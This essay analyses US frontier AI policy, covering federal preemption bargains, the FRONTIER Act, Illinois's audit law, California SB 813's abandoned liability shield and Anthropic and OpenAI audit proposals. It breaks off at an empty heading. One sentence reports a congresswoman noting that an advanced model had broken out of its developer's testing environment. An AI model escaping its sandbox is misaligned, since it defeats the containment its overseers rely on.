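Some people propose a bargain in which Congress would require frontier developers everywhere to disclose their safety practices, and states would give up the power to set their own rules on the subject. Developers would get a single set of rules, and people in states without a frontier law would get some protection. Ball's draft statute took this form. Thierer's position is compatible with it, since he suggested that Congress could combine preemption with new transparency requirements.

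The bargain has since become more demanding for developers. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described an early version, the June 2026 draft of the Great American AI Act. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party, according to the US Congress bill record. The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and to undergo an audit every year.

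The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation per day for breaking its disclosure and audit rules, according to a summary from Representative Trahan's office. The maximum for defying an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model is $10 million per violation per day. A developer that failed to publish its framework for 30 days could owe up to $30 million under the Act, compared with up to $1 million under SB 53 if a court counted the failure as one violation.

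In exchange, states couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. The summary lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets, so the limit appears to cover laws already in force despite the word "new." States would keep their general laws, including negligence, so the delivery driver could still sue. They could also protect minors and regulate the companies that use AI.

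OpenAI wants Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, though it also supported SB 813. CCIA has long wanted a single national standard, but it was not among the nine organizations that Trahan's office quoted praising the FRONTIER Act.

Some safety advocates reject the bargain because they think disclosure is too little in return. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that "mere transparency is insufficient". State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, rejects preemption itself and accuses Republican leaders of wanting to protect the companies that support them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'*, he also predicted that the audit requirement missing from SB 53 could return under California's next governor. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have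 prevented California from restoring that requirement.

On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed a revision that would give industry much less. It would make the federal law a floor, so any state law that protected the public more would survive. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, for example, the July version would override New York's 72-hour deadline. Under the revision, that deadline would stand, and a national developer would have to meet both it and the new federal duties. Someone would also have to decide which law protects the public more when, say, one has a shorter deadline but covers fewer incidents.

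Senators have discussed a fuller override of state law in exchange for stronger federal regulation. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Cruz was negotiating with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, over a bill that would displace state AI laws. The bill would require developers to design their models to prevent catastrophic risks and let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. Cruz wrote on X that the talks concerned biological and nuclear threats. Fifteen months earlier he had been trying to save a moratorium on state laws, but his terms for a national rule now included a federal power stronger than anything in SB 53.

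## The case for mandatory testing and audits

Thierer and the trade associations think state laws like California's require too much of developers, while other critics think they require too little. By September 2026, the latter group included the leaders of Anthropic and senior officials at OpenAI.

Suppose a developer's published framework says that before each release, one employee will spend an afternoon trying to get the model to explain how to make a dangerous virus. The employee does so, the model refuses, and the developer releases the model. The developer has kept its promise under SB 53, and the state could penalize it only if it had skipped the test. Any expert who reads the framework can call the test worthless, but nobody can make the developer run a better one.

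A private regulator of the kind Dean Ball proposed could refuse to certify this developer, but the developer doesn't have to apply. It can stay under ordinary negligence law, which does little to deter a company from risking a catastrophe whose damages it could never pay. An optional scheme is therefore least effective at restraining a company that is willing to risk the worst harms.

Supporters of compulsory audits can argue that one careless company outside a voluntary scheme could cause a catastrophe with a single model, even if the liability shield might persuade some other careless developers to join. They can also argue that thorough testing takes time, so a company that tests voluntarily may lose ground to rivals that don't. A rule that binds every large developer removes that disadvantage.

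### Amodei's change of position

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he no longer considered disclosure enough. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic thought AI might one day help people make biological weapons or itself act dangerously, but it couldn't say what form the risks would take or how best to test for them. So a detailed law written then could easily have missed the worst risks.

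Anthropic had made the mistake of setting requirements too early in its own safety policy. Amodei wrote that when the company sets fixed requirements for future models, minor ones can take up 95 percent of the compliance effort while major risks are left out. A company can revise its policy much more easily than a legislature can amend a statute. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure laws, including SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and expected the evidence they produced to guide stricter rules later.

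Amodei thinks the time for mandatory testing and audits has come. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the company's proposals, says the model found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and browser. He thinks biological risks may follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own may come soon after. He doesn't say how much of the evidence came from the disclosure laws.

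He now wants "more serious and binding regulation", modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. Airplanes are essential to the economy, but a badly designed one can kill hundreds of people, so manufacturers can't choose whether to have them certified. Amodei would require a qualified third party to test the most powerful models for four risks:

- cyberattacks;
- biological weapons;
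- loss of control of AI systems;
- automated research and development that could make the other three worse.

The government could block or reverse the release of a model that posed unacceptable risks in one of these areas. The tester could be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects. Amodei calls the private option "regulatory markets", Hadfield and Clark's term for their compulsory scheme. He adds that even these rules may be too weak if models come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

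One weakness of the aviation comparison is that aircraft inspectors have accepted tests and a long record of crashes to learn from, while AI evaluators have neither. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its Advanced AI Framework, published alongside the essay, that "a mature independent evaluation ecosystem does not yet exist".

### Anthropic's rules for evaluators

The framework would cover companies that develop models using more than 10^25 training operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold. To be covered, a company would also need more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or more than $1 billion in annual spending on AI research and development. Covered companies would publish a report on their models' risks at least every six months and certify each year that they had followed their own safety frameworks.

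Within six months of the law's enactment, each company would have to start regularly engaging an independent evaluator. The evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question the company. It would then publish its own review, stating whether the company's redactions were justified and whether it disagreed with the overall risk assessment. It would have to protect confidential information, but the company generally couldn't stop it from publishing criticism.

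An evaluator could tell the public when a company's testing is too weak to show that a model is safe, such as when one employee questions the model for an afternoon. But the company might then look for a more lenient evaluator, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators on their rigor and randomly assign highly rated ones to developers, particularly when the stakes are high. A common industry fund could pay the evaluators. Ball's plan instead lets developers choose their regulator, and relies mainly on the threat of revoking the regulator's license to keep it strict.

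Anthropic offers several ways to give a government agency power over releases. Under the main one, the agency could act on four grounds:

1. The company hasn't completed or published the required documents or evaluations.
2. The evaluator wasn't qualified or independent enough.
3. The evaluator didn't have enough time or access.
4. The company's or the evaluator's assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe even with the safeguards in place.

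The agency could seek fines, stop the company from releasing more models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, restrict a model already in use. To prevent abuse, legislators could make the agency go to court first, or forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second safeguard, if the agency had evidence of a danger that both the company and the evaluator had missed, it couldn't block the model on that evidence alone.

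The framework also rejects the bargain at the center of Ball's plan. Anthropic writes that compliance should not confer "immunity, a safe harbor, or a presumption against liability" under state law. A developer that passed every test would have no special defense against the delivery driver's claim. Anthropic also opposes preemption unless Congress passes a law at least as strong as Anthropic's strongest proposals. Even then, it would let federal law displace only state rules that cover the same safety functions.

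### OpenAI's call for mandatory rules

OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, published a blueprint for national rules eight days before Anthropic's framework. The blueprint proposed independent audits, a stronger CAISI (the federal technical office) and "no blanket safe harbors", according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In exchange, Congress would preempt state laws on frontier safety.

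On 9 September 2026, the day Newsom signed SB 813, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, went further and asked Congress for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. He said voluntary commitments were no longer enough, partly because AI could speed up its own development, according to The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reported that the measures OpenAI wanted included common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluations before release.

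Under a capability-based rule, a developer's duties depend on what its model can do rather than on how much computing power went into it. This would answer Newsom's objection to SB 1047, that a small model can be as dangerous as a large one. It would also require reliable ways to measure dangerous capabilities. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticized OpenAI's June blueprint for describing preemption in far more detail than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depended.

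Six days after Lehane's post, OpenAI said it supported parts of the federal FRONTIER Act. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for third-party assessment, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

### Illinois requires an audit

Illinois was the first state to make audits compulsory. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026), and most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later. The law sets detailed requirements for auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

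Only the state's attorney general can enforce it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

The law firm Cooley (2026) describes SB 315 as a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them demonstrate that their procedures work as intended. That largely addresses Ball's complaint that nobody checks whether developers follow their own frameworks. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors check companies against the companies' own standards, so an audit doesn't fix a poor framework. If the developer with the worthless virus test had an employee spend the whole afternoon on it, an Illinois auditor could still report full compliance.

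### The federal proposals

The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026, would give auditors more to judge. CAISI would license private assessors (IVOs), and every frontier developer with more than $500 million in revenue would have to retain one. According to Representative Obernolte's office, the IVO would check whether the developer had followed its framework and assess whether the framework achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The second assessment would let the IVO find the virus test inadequate. IAPP's *A view from DC* reported that the audits would happen twice a year.

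The draft authorized $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 and allowed CAISI to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence or used obsolete methods. It also made IVOs immune from claims over losses caused by models they had audited, whereas Ball wanted liability protection for developers. The delivery driver could have sued the developer but not the IVO that approved its framework. The immunity might persuade more organizations to become auditors, but a careless auditor would risk little except its license and fees.

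The draft's three-year preemption covered only state and local laws that specifically target the development of AI models, so states would have kept their common-law remedies and their rules on how people use AI. If Congress had passed the draft in January 2027, Illinois probably couldn't have enforced its audit requirement until January 2030, two years after the audits were due to begin.

Congress has not passed it. In July, Obernolte and Trahan reworked the draft's frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill in September as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026).

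The new bill divides developers into tiers by revenue and spending over three years. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending needs an annual compliance audit. Only a developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending must also retain a licensed IVO, which assesses it continuously instead of twice a year.

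The audits apply only to developers that meet both criteria, so a company like Safe Superintelligence could spend billions of dollars on research and avoid the audits by selling nothing. Ball's draft federal law would cover that company, and so would Anthropic's framework once the company spent more than $1 billion a year.

| | Ball's 2025 plan | Illinois SB 315 | Great American AI Act draft | FRONTIER Act as introduced |
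|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | Voluntary | Compulsory for large developers | Compulsory for large developers | Compulsory for large developers |
| Private assessor | Licensed private regulator | Independent auditor | Licensed IVO | Independent auditor, plus a licensed IVO for the largest developers |
| What it judges | Compliance with the regulator's standards | Compliance with the developer's framework | Compliance and adequacy | Compliance, plus adequacy for the largest developers |
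| Frequency | Yearly | Yearly | Twice a year | Yearly audit, continuous IVO assessment |
| Developer's reward | Safe harbor | None | None | None |

The US Congress bill text of the FRONTIER Act also defines "acceptable" to mean that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the size and probability of each. In a hypothetical example, a model would save 1,000 lives a year by speeding up drug research, but would have a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone start a pandemic that kills a million people. That risk averages 100 deaths a year, so the model passes. If the true chance is 1 in 500, the average is 2,000 deaths a year and the model fails. An IVO would have great difficulty telling those two probabilities apart, and the developer would have a strong incentive to be optimistic about the drug benefits.

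The bill gives the IVO a strong reason to report problems, though. If a model it assessed turns out to be unacceptably risky, the IVO loses its license unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make.

### How AGI-aware conservatives have responded

Ball appears not to have published a detailed view on the compulsory audits in Illinois or those proposed in Congress. But Illinois's 2028 start date fits his February 2026 prediction that independent verification would be ready within a year or two, and the FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs fit his preference for private bodies under federal oversight. A federal power to stop a release is harder to reconcile with his wish to keep government action narrow. His employer supports parts of the bill, but that doesn't mean he has endorsed it himself.

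Hammond appears to have taken no public position on SB 315 or the federal proposals. Fathom, which first promoted voluntary certification, praised the compulsory version. *Fathom Applauds Introduction of the FRONTIER Act* approves of a single public standard that competing licensed organizations would apply with their own methods.

Republican legislators have been more forthcoming, though it isn't clear how many of them expect AGI soon. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Obernolte's office, Scott Franklin of Florida said the bill would affect only a handful of companies and spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". Erin Houchin of Indiana pointed out that an advanced model had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week.

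Senator Josh Hawley wanted the government, rather than private assessors, to test powerful AI models. In 2025, he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed that the Department of Energy do this before the models' release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

### Cost, capture and blocked releases

Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that industry critics objected to the June draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing requirements. The audit fees alone probably wouldn't burden the companies involved. If an audit cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, a developer that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold would pay about 1.5 percent of its average annual AI spending. Late releases and wasted effort could cost much more. Amodei's experience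 with Anthropic's own policy suggests that developers could spend most of their compliance budget on checks that hardly reduce the danger, and an auditor who strictly enforced those checks would make the waste harder to avoid.

The companies asking for regulation could also benefit from it. OpenAI asked California in August to add rules to SB 53, and Fortune (2026) raised the possibility that it wanted a regulatory moat against competitors. OpenAI and Anthropic can afford auditors and already run many of the tests that a law would require. Both were preparing to go public, which gave them another reason to look responsible.

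CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies in the industry already did became law. Legislators may have chosen rules they knew companies could follow, or the leading companies may in effect have written the rules for everyone else.

Anthropic's proposals don't look much like an attempt to escape regulation, since they would tie penalties to global revenue and give the company no protection from lawsuits. The size thresholds also limit how much the rules could shield large companies from competition, because they exempt startups. The burden would be greatest for a fast-growing rival, which would have to meet standards that its larger competitors had helped to shape.

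A power to block releases also raises the fear that officials will use it against companies they dislike. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and an IVO that finds such a risk must refer it to the secretary within 72 hours. A provisional order expires after 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days and requires a written finding, and renewing it requires a new one. The developer can demand a hearing, where the secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court, according to Representative Trahan's office.

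These limits would make a political vendetta difficult to sustain, but 45 days is a long time in a market where companies update their models almost weekly. A mistaken order could also keep a useful model from people who need it, such as engineers trying to repair software before attackers exploit it. Failing to block a dangerous model in time could be irreversible, because if the developer had already published the model's weights, the secretary could order it to stop distributing them but couldn't recall the existing copies.

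## Whether certification should limit liability: what happened to SB 813

Illinois requires large frontier developers to undergo audits and gives them nothing in return. California's SB 813 originally made certification voluntary and offered certified developers protection from lawsuits. Between March 2025 and September 2026, legislators weakened that protection, then removed it, and passed what was left of the bill.

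The bill's history is the main test so far of whether legislators will accept Ball's bargain. No developer ever held a certificate, so the history provides no evidence about whether the bargain would make AI safer.

### From a full defense to none

SB 813 started in February 2025 as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep client records. On 26 March its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, replaced the entire text, according to the bill's record at CalMatters. The new version required the attorney general to designate at least one private body as an MRO, for three years at a time. Applicants had to submit a plan for auditing AI models and applications. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but couldn't change it.

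The bill gave a developer an affirmative defense against claims for personal injury or property damage if its product was certified when the injury happened. The only exception was intentional misconduct, whereas the plan that Fathom, the bill's sponsor, had published also excluded reckless companies.

The bill also protected more companies than Ball's plan did. Its text didn't restrict the defense to developers, and staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee thought it would cover businesses that deployed a certified product, and even end users.

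The defense stayed in the bill for five weeks, until McNerney agreed to replace it with a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The committee then voted 10 to 0 for the bill on 29 April. The presumption covered only developers, and a plaintiff could overcome it with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it.

Staff of the Senate Appropriations Committee expected the presumption to add to the work of the courts, where an eight-hour day costs about $10,500 in staff time. They thought it might even encourage people to bring claims they otherwise wouldn't, but didn't explain why a rule that favors defendants would do that. The committee held the bill on 23 May, ending its progress for the year. Neither full chamber ever voted on a version that limited liability.

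Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman had promised a different type of legal protection, but the amendments of 5 January 2026 removed the presumption without replacing it. They also moved the job of choosing private assessors, now called IVOs, from the attorney general to a new state commission. A Senate floor analysis from that month lists no legal protection among the bill's provisions, although its cost estimate still describes the old presumption. The Senate passed this version 31 to 7.

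In June legislators expanded the commission's task to writing two levels of standards. A minimum standard would test whether an AI system met the requirements of California law. An advanced standard, which only IVOs would apply, would test whether the system went well beyond them. A developer whose published framework promises to test its model with one afternoon of questions about making a virus could pass a minimum audit by keeping that promise, but an advanced standard could have required a better test.

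In late August, legislators dropped both the commission and its standards. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff had expected ongoing costs, probably totaling tens of millions of dollars. The state's Department of Technology, which reviews SB 53's definitions, had warned that two state bodies might make conflicting recommendations about the same models. The California Chamber of Commerce had doubted that seven commissioners could know enough about medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI.

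The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6 on 30 August, and the Senate agreed without opposition. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives the Senate vote as 37 to 0 in its list of actions and 39 to 0 in its roll call, which is why reports of the vote differ. Summaries of the bill can also mislead. In mid-September, GovBuddy printed a description of the commission above the signed text, although the law does not create the commission.

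### What the final law does

Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney. The law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to publish the requirements for becoming an IVO and the procedures for suspending one. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

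The final law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO or the agency to designate one. The 2025 versions required the attorney general to choose at least one MRO, and critics objected that he might have to accept an unfit applicant. The final law avoids that problem, but California could end up with detailed criteria and nobody who meets them. An IVO's first annual report can't come until a year after its designation. If the agency uses all the time the law allows, legislators will see no reports before 2029.

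The state also sets no safety standard for models. An applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether the applicant is competent and independent. In this respect the law resembles Ball's plan, in which private bodies write the standards, but it lacks the reward meant to attract developers.

### One injury under each version

The example of the delivery driver injured in a warehouse shows the effect of each change. Suppose the developer's engineers never checked whether their AI agent would obey a stop command while moving a load, though any reasonable engineer would have. The private assessor's tests also missed the problem, so the agent had a valid certificate when it failed to stop and crushed the driver's foot. The warehouse manager had seen two near misses that month and kept the agent running.

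| Version | Effect of the certificate | What the driver must prove against the developer | What he must prove against the warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Complete defense | Intentional misconduct | Intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Presumption of reasonable care | Carelessness, with evidence that overcomes the presumption | Carelessness |
| January 2026 | None stated | Carelessness | Carelessness |
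| July 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence | Carelessness | Carelessness |
| Final law | An audit is relevant evidence | Carelessness | Carelessness |

In every version he must also prove that the misconduct or carelessness caused his injury.

The driver would probably recover nothing under the March 2025 version. He could prove that the engineers skipped an obvious test and the manager ignored the near misses, but none of them meant to hurt him. He could still have sued the developer under the narrower shield in Ball's paper, because nobody misused the agent.

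The presumption in the May 2025 version was probably much closer to ordinary negligence than to immunity, because a plaintiff in a negligence case already has to prove carelessness. A plaintiff could use records showing that nobody ran the relevant test to overcome the presumption, and one with no evidence would lose even without it.

The presumption matters most when a victim's only evidence is the accident, and the jury must decide whether to infer from it that someone was careless. Legislators could have strengthened the presumption by requiring clear and convincing evidence from the plaintiff, but they didn't. Developers therefore lost most of their protection in April 2025, when legislators removed the affirmative defense, and relatively little in January 2026.

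The driver might also be able to sue without proving carelessness. If a court treated the agent as a defective product, California law could make the developer pay however careful it had been. The March 2025 defense would have blocked this claim too, because it covered any claim for personal injury or property damage. A presumption of reasonable care would have done little against it, since the claim doesn't depend on whether the developer was careful.

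The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit. The Assembly's privacy committee added this wording in July 2026. It applies to the fact that an audit took place, whatever the findings, so both sides can use the audit. The developer can tell the jury that an expert examined its agent. The driver's lawyer can reply that the expert never tried the stop command, or can quote any criticism in the expert's report.

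California courts could probably do all this already, as the trial lawyers' group argued in 2025. The final clause nearly enacts the position of the bill's opponents.

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, still objected to the clause. It told legislators that the law gives weight in court to "identified standards" without defining them, and that voluntary audits might come to be expected of every company.

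The text supports the first complaint. It requires the agency to identify existing standards while deciding who qualifies as an IVO. The resulting criteria concern an assessor's expertise and independence, not how safe a warehouse agent should be. A judge may therefore have to decide whether an audit of the agent followed any "identified" standard.

On the second complaint, the law protects companies from liability "solely" for failing to meet a standard, so a plaintiff can still mention the failure alongside other evidence.

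### The case against immunity

Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee based their argument on a hypothetical self-driving car crash. A developer gets its driving software certified and sells it to a company with a fleet of cars. The fleet company notices serious safety problems but sends the cars out anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The staff wrote that under the March 2025 text, the pedestrian's family could sue neither company. The MRO might lose its designation, but the bill didn't require it to pay anyone. The only party the staff thought the family might still be able to sue was the attorney general, who had designated the MRO.

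The example is a strong objection to that text but a weaker one to Ball's plan. His safe harbor protects developers but not the businesses that use their products, so the family could sue the fleet company. If the developer had known about the problems and hidden them, it would lose its protection because of the deceit.

The staff's argument about incentives applies more widely. They expected a certified developer to do only what its certificate required, because looking for further dangers would cost money without saving any. They wrote that SB 813 set a ceiling for AI safety, whereas SB 1047 would have set a floor. They also thought no certification process could foresee every risk in a complex system that people use in unpredictable ways.

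A coalition of consumer and children's groups told the committee that the defense would cover recklessness. If an armed AI drone shot down a passenger plane by accident, its developer would escape liability as long as the drone was certified and the developer hadn't meant to hit the plane. The certificate would protect the developer even if the MRO had already begun to withdraw it, because the bill required only that the product be certified at the time of the injury.

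These groups wanted the state to regulate AI directly, like other products that can cause substantial harm. They also questioned who would run the new system. Fathom had told committee staff that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to become an MRO, and named itself as one of them. The groups weren't sure anyone else could qualify. Because the attorney general had to designate at least one MRO, the bill Fathom sponsored might have made it the only supplier of a valuable legal protection.

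That interest is a good reason to check Fathom's claims, but trial lawyers on the other side had an interest too, because they earn fees from the lawsuits that a shield would have blocked. Fathom kept supporting SB 813 after the shield was removed, which suggests that it wanted more than to protect developers from liability, although it could still apply to be an IVO under the final law.

### Whether lawsuits make developers careful

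The staff assumes that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful. Ball replies that juries are unpredictable when they judge AI. If a careful developer is about as likely to lose in court as a careless one, it gains little by being careful.

A hypothetical example shows when each side is right. Suppose a flaw causes $5 million of injuries in an average year. Fixing it costs the developer $2 million and cuts the injuries to $1 million, so the fix is worthwhile for society. But the developer will make the fix only if doing so saves it more than $2 million in damages.

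| Situation | Damages without the fix ($ million) | Damages with the fix ($ million) | Saving ($ million) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courts usually recognize care: developer pays 60% of losses if careless, 10% if careful | 3.0 | 0.1 | 2.9 | Fixes the flaw |
| Courts can't tell: developer pays 40% of losses either way | 2.0 | 0.4 | 1.6 | Leaves it |
| Certificate is a full defense, and the standard ignores the flaw | 0 | 0 | 0 | Leaves it |
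| Certificate is a full defense, and the standard requires the fix | 3.0, because the developer loses its certificate | 0 | 3.0 | Fixes the flaw |

Ball is right that tort law deters poorly when courts are confused. In the second row, a developer facing full tort liability still doesn't fix the flaw. But immunity improves on this only if the private assessor anticipated the flaw. A jury has the advantage of judging after the accident, when the flaw is known. Certification is therefore more promising for familiar dangers with good tests than for the surprises that worry people about frontier AI.

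Legislators could have limited the protection to the risks an assessor had certified. Freedman described to Axios a system in which a company gets certified for one kind of risk, such as children's safety. That certificate could limit liability for harm to children while leaving the developer fully liable for everything else. The warehouse driver could then have sued unless an assessor had specifically approved the agent's ability to stop. No version of SB 813 combined specialized certificates with specialized protection. The January 2026 version let IVOs specialize, but by then the bill no longer limited liability.

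The March 2025 text could also have made developers more reluctant to write down the risks they find, a problem Ball wanted a shield to solve. A developer could lose its defense only through intentional misconduct, so a memo about the stop command might have been the most damaging evidence against it. Judiciary staff saw the same problem with companies that buy AI products, which would have had reason not to examine them because their protection would also have depended on what they knew.

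A better-drafted defense could have rewarded disclosure by protecting developers only against risks they had reported to their assessor. The 2025 bill came close by requiring every MRO applicant to explain how it would get developers to disclose risks and incidents, but the defense didn't depend on whether the developer had disclosed anything.

The final law leaves developers with Ball's original problem and may add to it. A plaintiff may be able to use an IVO's frank report on an agent's weaknesses, so a cautious lawyer might advise the developer not to commission one. Legislators could keep such reports out of court and still leave developers liable. The driver would then have to prove his case from the developer's ordinary records. Federal law gives similar protection to certain reports that hospitals make to patient safety organizations.

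It would help to know how a safe harbor changes conduct, and Ohio has had one outside AI since 2018. A company sued there in tort over a data breach, on the claim that its security was unreasonable, has an affirmative defense if it followed a written security program that reasonably conforms to a recognized framework. The company must show the court that it followed the program, because the Ohio law, unlike the first version of SB 813, gives no legal force to a certificate.

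Ohio's companies don't register to use the defense, so researchers can't easily tell which ones improved their security because of the law and which already had good programs. The law is a useful drafting model for California, but it doesn't show whether certified AI developers would take more care.

### Who opposed the shield

Trial lawyers and consumer groups were the obvious opponents of limiting liability, but the technology industry's associations (the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Chamber of Progress) opposed the 2025 bill even though it offered their members protection from lawsuits. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the terms "heightened care" and "significant harm" were unclear, and it didn't want the attorney general's office judging technical plans.

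Ball's bargain depends on developers wanting legal protection enough to accept a private regulator in exchange. The trade associations evidently thought the protection in this version was not worth the burden. Individual frontier developers might have disagreed, since an association also represents many companies that have little to fear from lawsuits over AI.

After the January 2026 amendments, TechNet complained that the bill "lacks clear incentives". TechNet had also opposed the bill when it included the liability shield, a very large incentive, so restoring the shield might not have won its support. Its objection is still reasonable. Judiciary staff had suggested in 2025 that customers' trust might be enough of a reward, and Fathom made a similar argument about competitive advantage, but neither could point to developers that had joined such a scheme for those reasons.

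Opposition to the bill shrank as lawmakers removed its provisions. By July 2026, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed neither the trial lawyers nor the consumer coalition among the opponents. By the final vote, the Senate's analysis listed only the Business Software Alliance against the bill, with Anthropic, Fathom and the advocacy group Encode in favor.

The record only partly supports the conclusion that removing the liability shield let the bill pass. The Judiciary Committee approved the weaker presumption without a single vote against it, and the bill then stopped in a committee that deals with costs. Legislators later removed an expensive commission as well, so the bill was cheaper, vaguer and less threatening to industry by the time they passed it. The record does show that the full defense had little support outside the bill's sponsor and the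 scholars who signed its letter. It also shows that no industry association supported the bill, so there was no such support to lose when legislators removed the remaining protection.

### AB 1405 and the registry of auditors

Newsom signed a companion bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026). Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan proposed the registry in 2025 as a central place for companies to find an auditor for any audit that state law required. Her bill also included a way for people to report auditors' misconduct.

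As of July 2026, California had not enacted any requirement for independent audits of AI systems, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators had put audit provisions in at least four other AI bills, including SB 53, but later removed them.

The committee's staff found a likely reason in a letter opposing AB 1405. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and two other trade associations wrote that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common procedures and no rules of conduct for auditors. The staff concluded that legislators couldn't successfully require audits until the state had decided who was fit to do them. The industry's objection therefore supported two bills that set up the profession first.

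The two laws are meant to create different kinds of assessor. A registered auditor checks whether a company has the internal controls that state law requires. An IVO examines the risks of the AI system itself. In its letter supporting SB 813, Anthropic described the IVO's work as checking a developer's homework. In the warehouse case, an auditor might confirm that the developer had a procedure for testing agents, while an IVO might put the agent in front of a load and tell it to stop.

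The text of SB 813 blurs this distinction. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who audits internal controls. Under a later clause, however, an IVO doesn't have to audit legal compliance in order to register. The clause is probably meant to admit specialist testing groups that don't want to check paperwork. The Government Operations Agency will have to interpret these definitions when it writes its criteria.

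The laws could become more important if California brings back compulsory audits, as Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has predicted it will. Legislators would then already have a list of auditors and a definition of competence. SB 813 also directs the agency to avoid duplicate work where it can, so a developer that pays for an Illinois audit might be able to use the same report in California.

### Ohio, Connecticut and Virginia

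California was the first state to enact a framework for IVOs, but others were considering one, including Ohio in HB 628. TechNet still described the Ohio bill as a proposal in the summer of 2026, when it warned California that each state was developing its own version. The bill must pass by the end of Ohio's two-year legislative session on 31 December 2026, or it will have to be reintroduced.

The Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) gives the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science only $25,000 to study the idea.

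Connecticut went further by including a voluntary pilot program for IVOs in SB 5, apparently the broad AI law that Governor Ned Lamont signed. The pilot could be the first chance to see which companies volunteer for an outside assessment, and how many. If only companies with strong safety records volunteered, the assessors would learn little about the developers most likely to hurt someone.

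## Whether private oversight would stay strict

In a voluntary scheme, a private regulator that refuses to certify a model may lose the developer's fees to a more lenient rival. Regulators might then compete by demanding less, a race to the bottom that Dean Ball designed his plan to prevent. The approach of AGI could also weaken private oversight, because a developer that expects to transform the world within a few years may not care much about keeping a certificate or avoiding a lawsuit.

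### Whether a government would revoke the license

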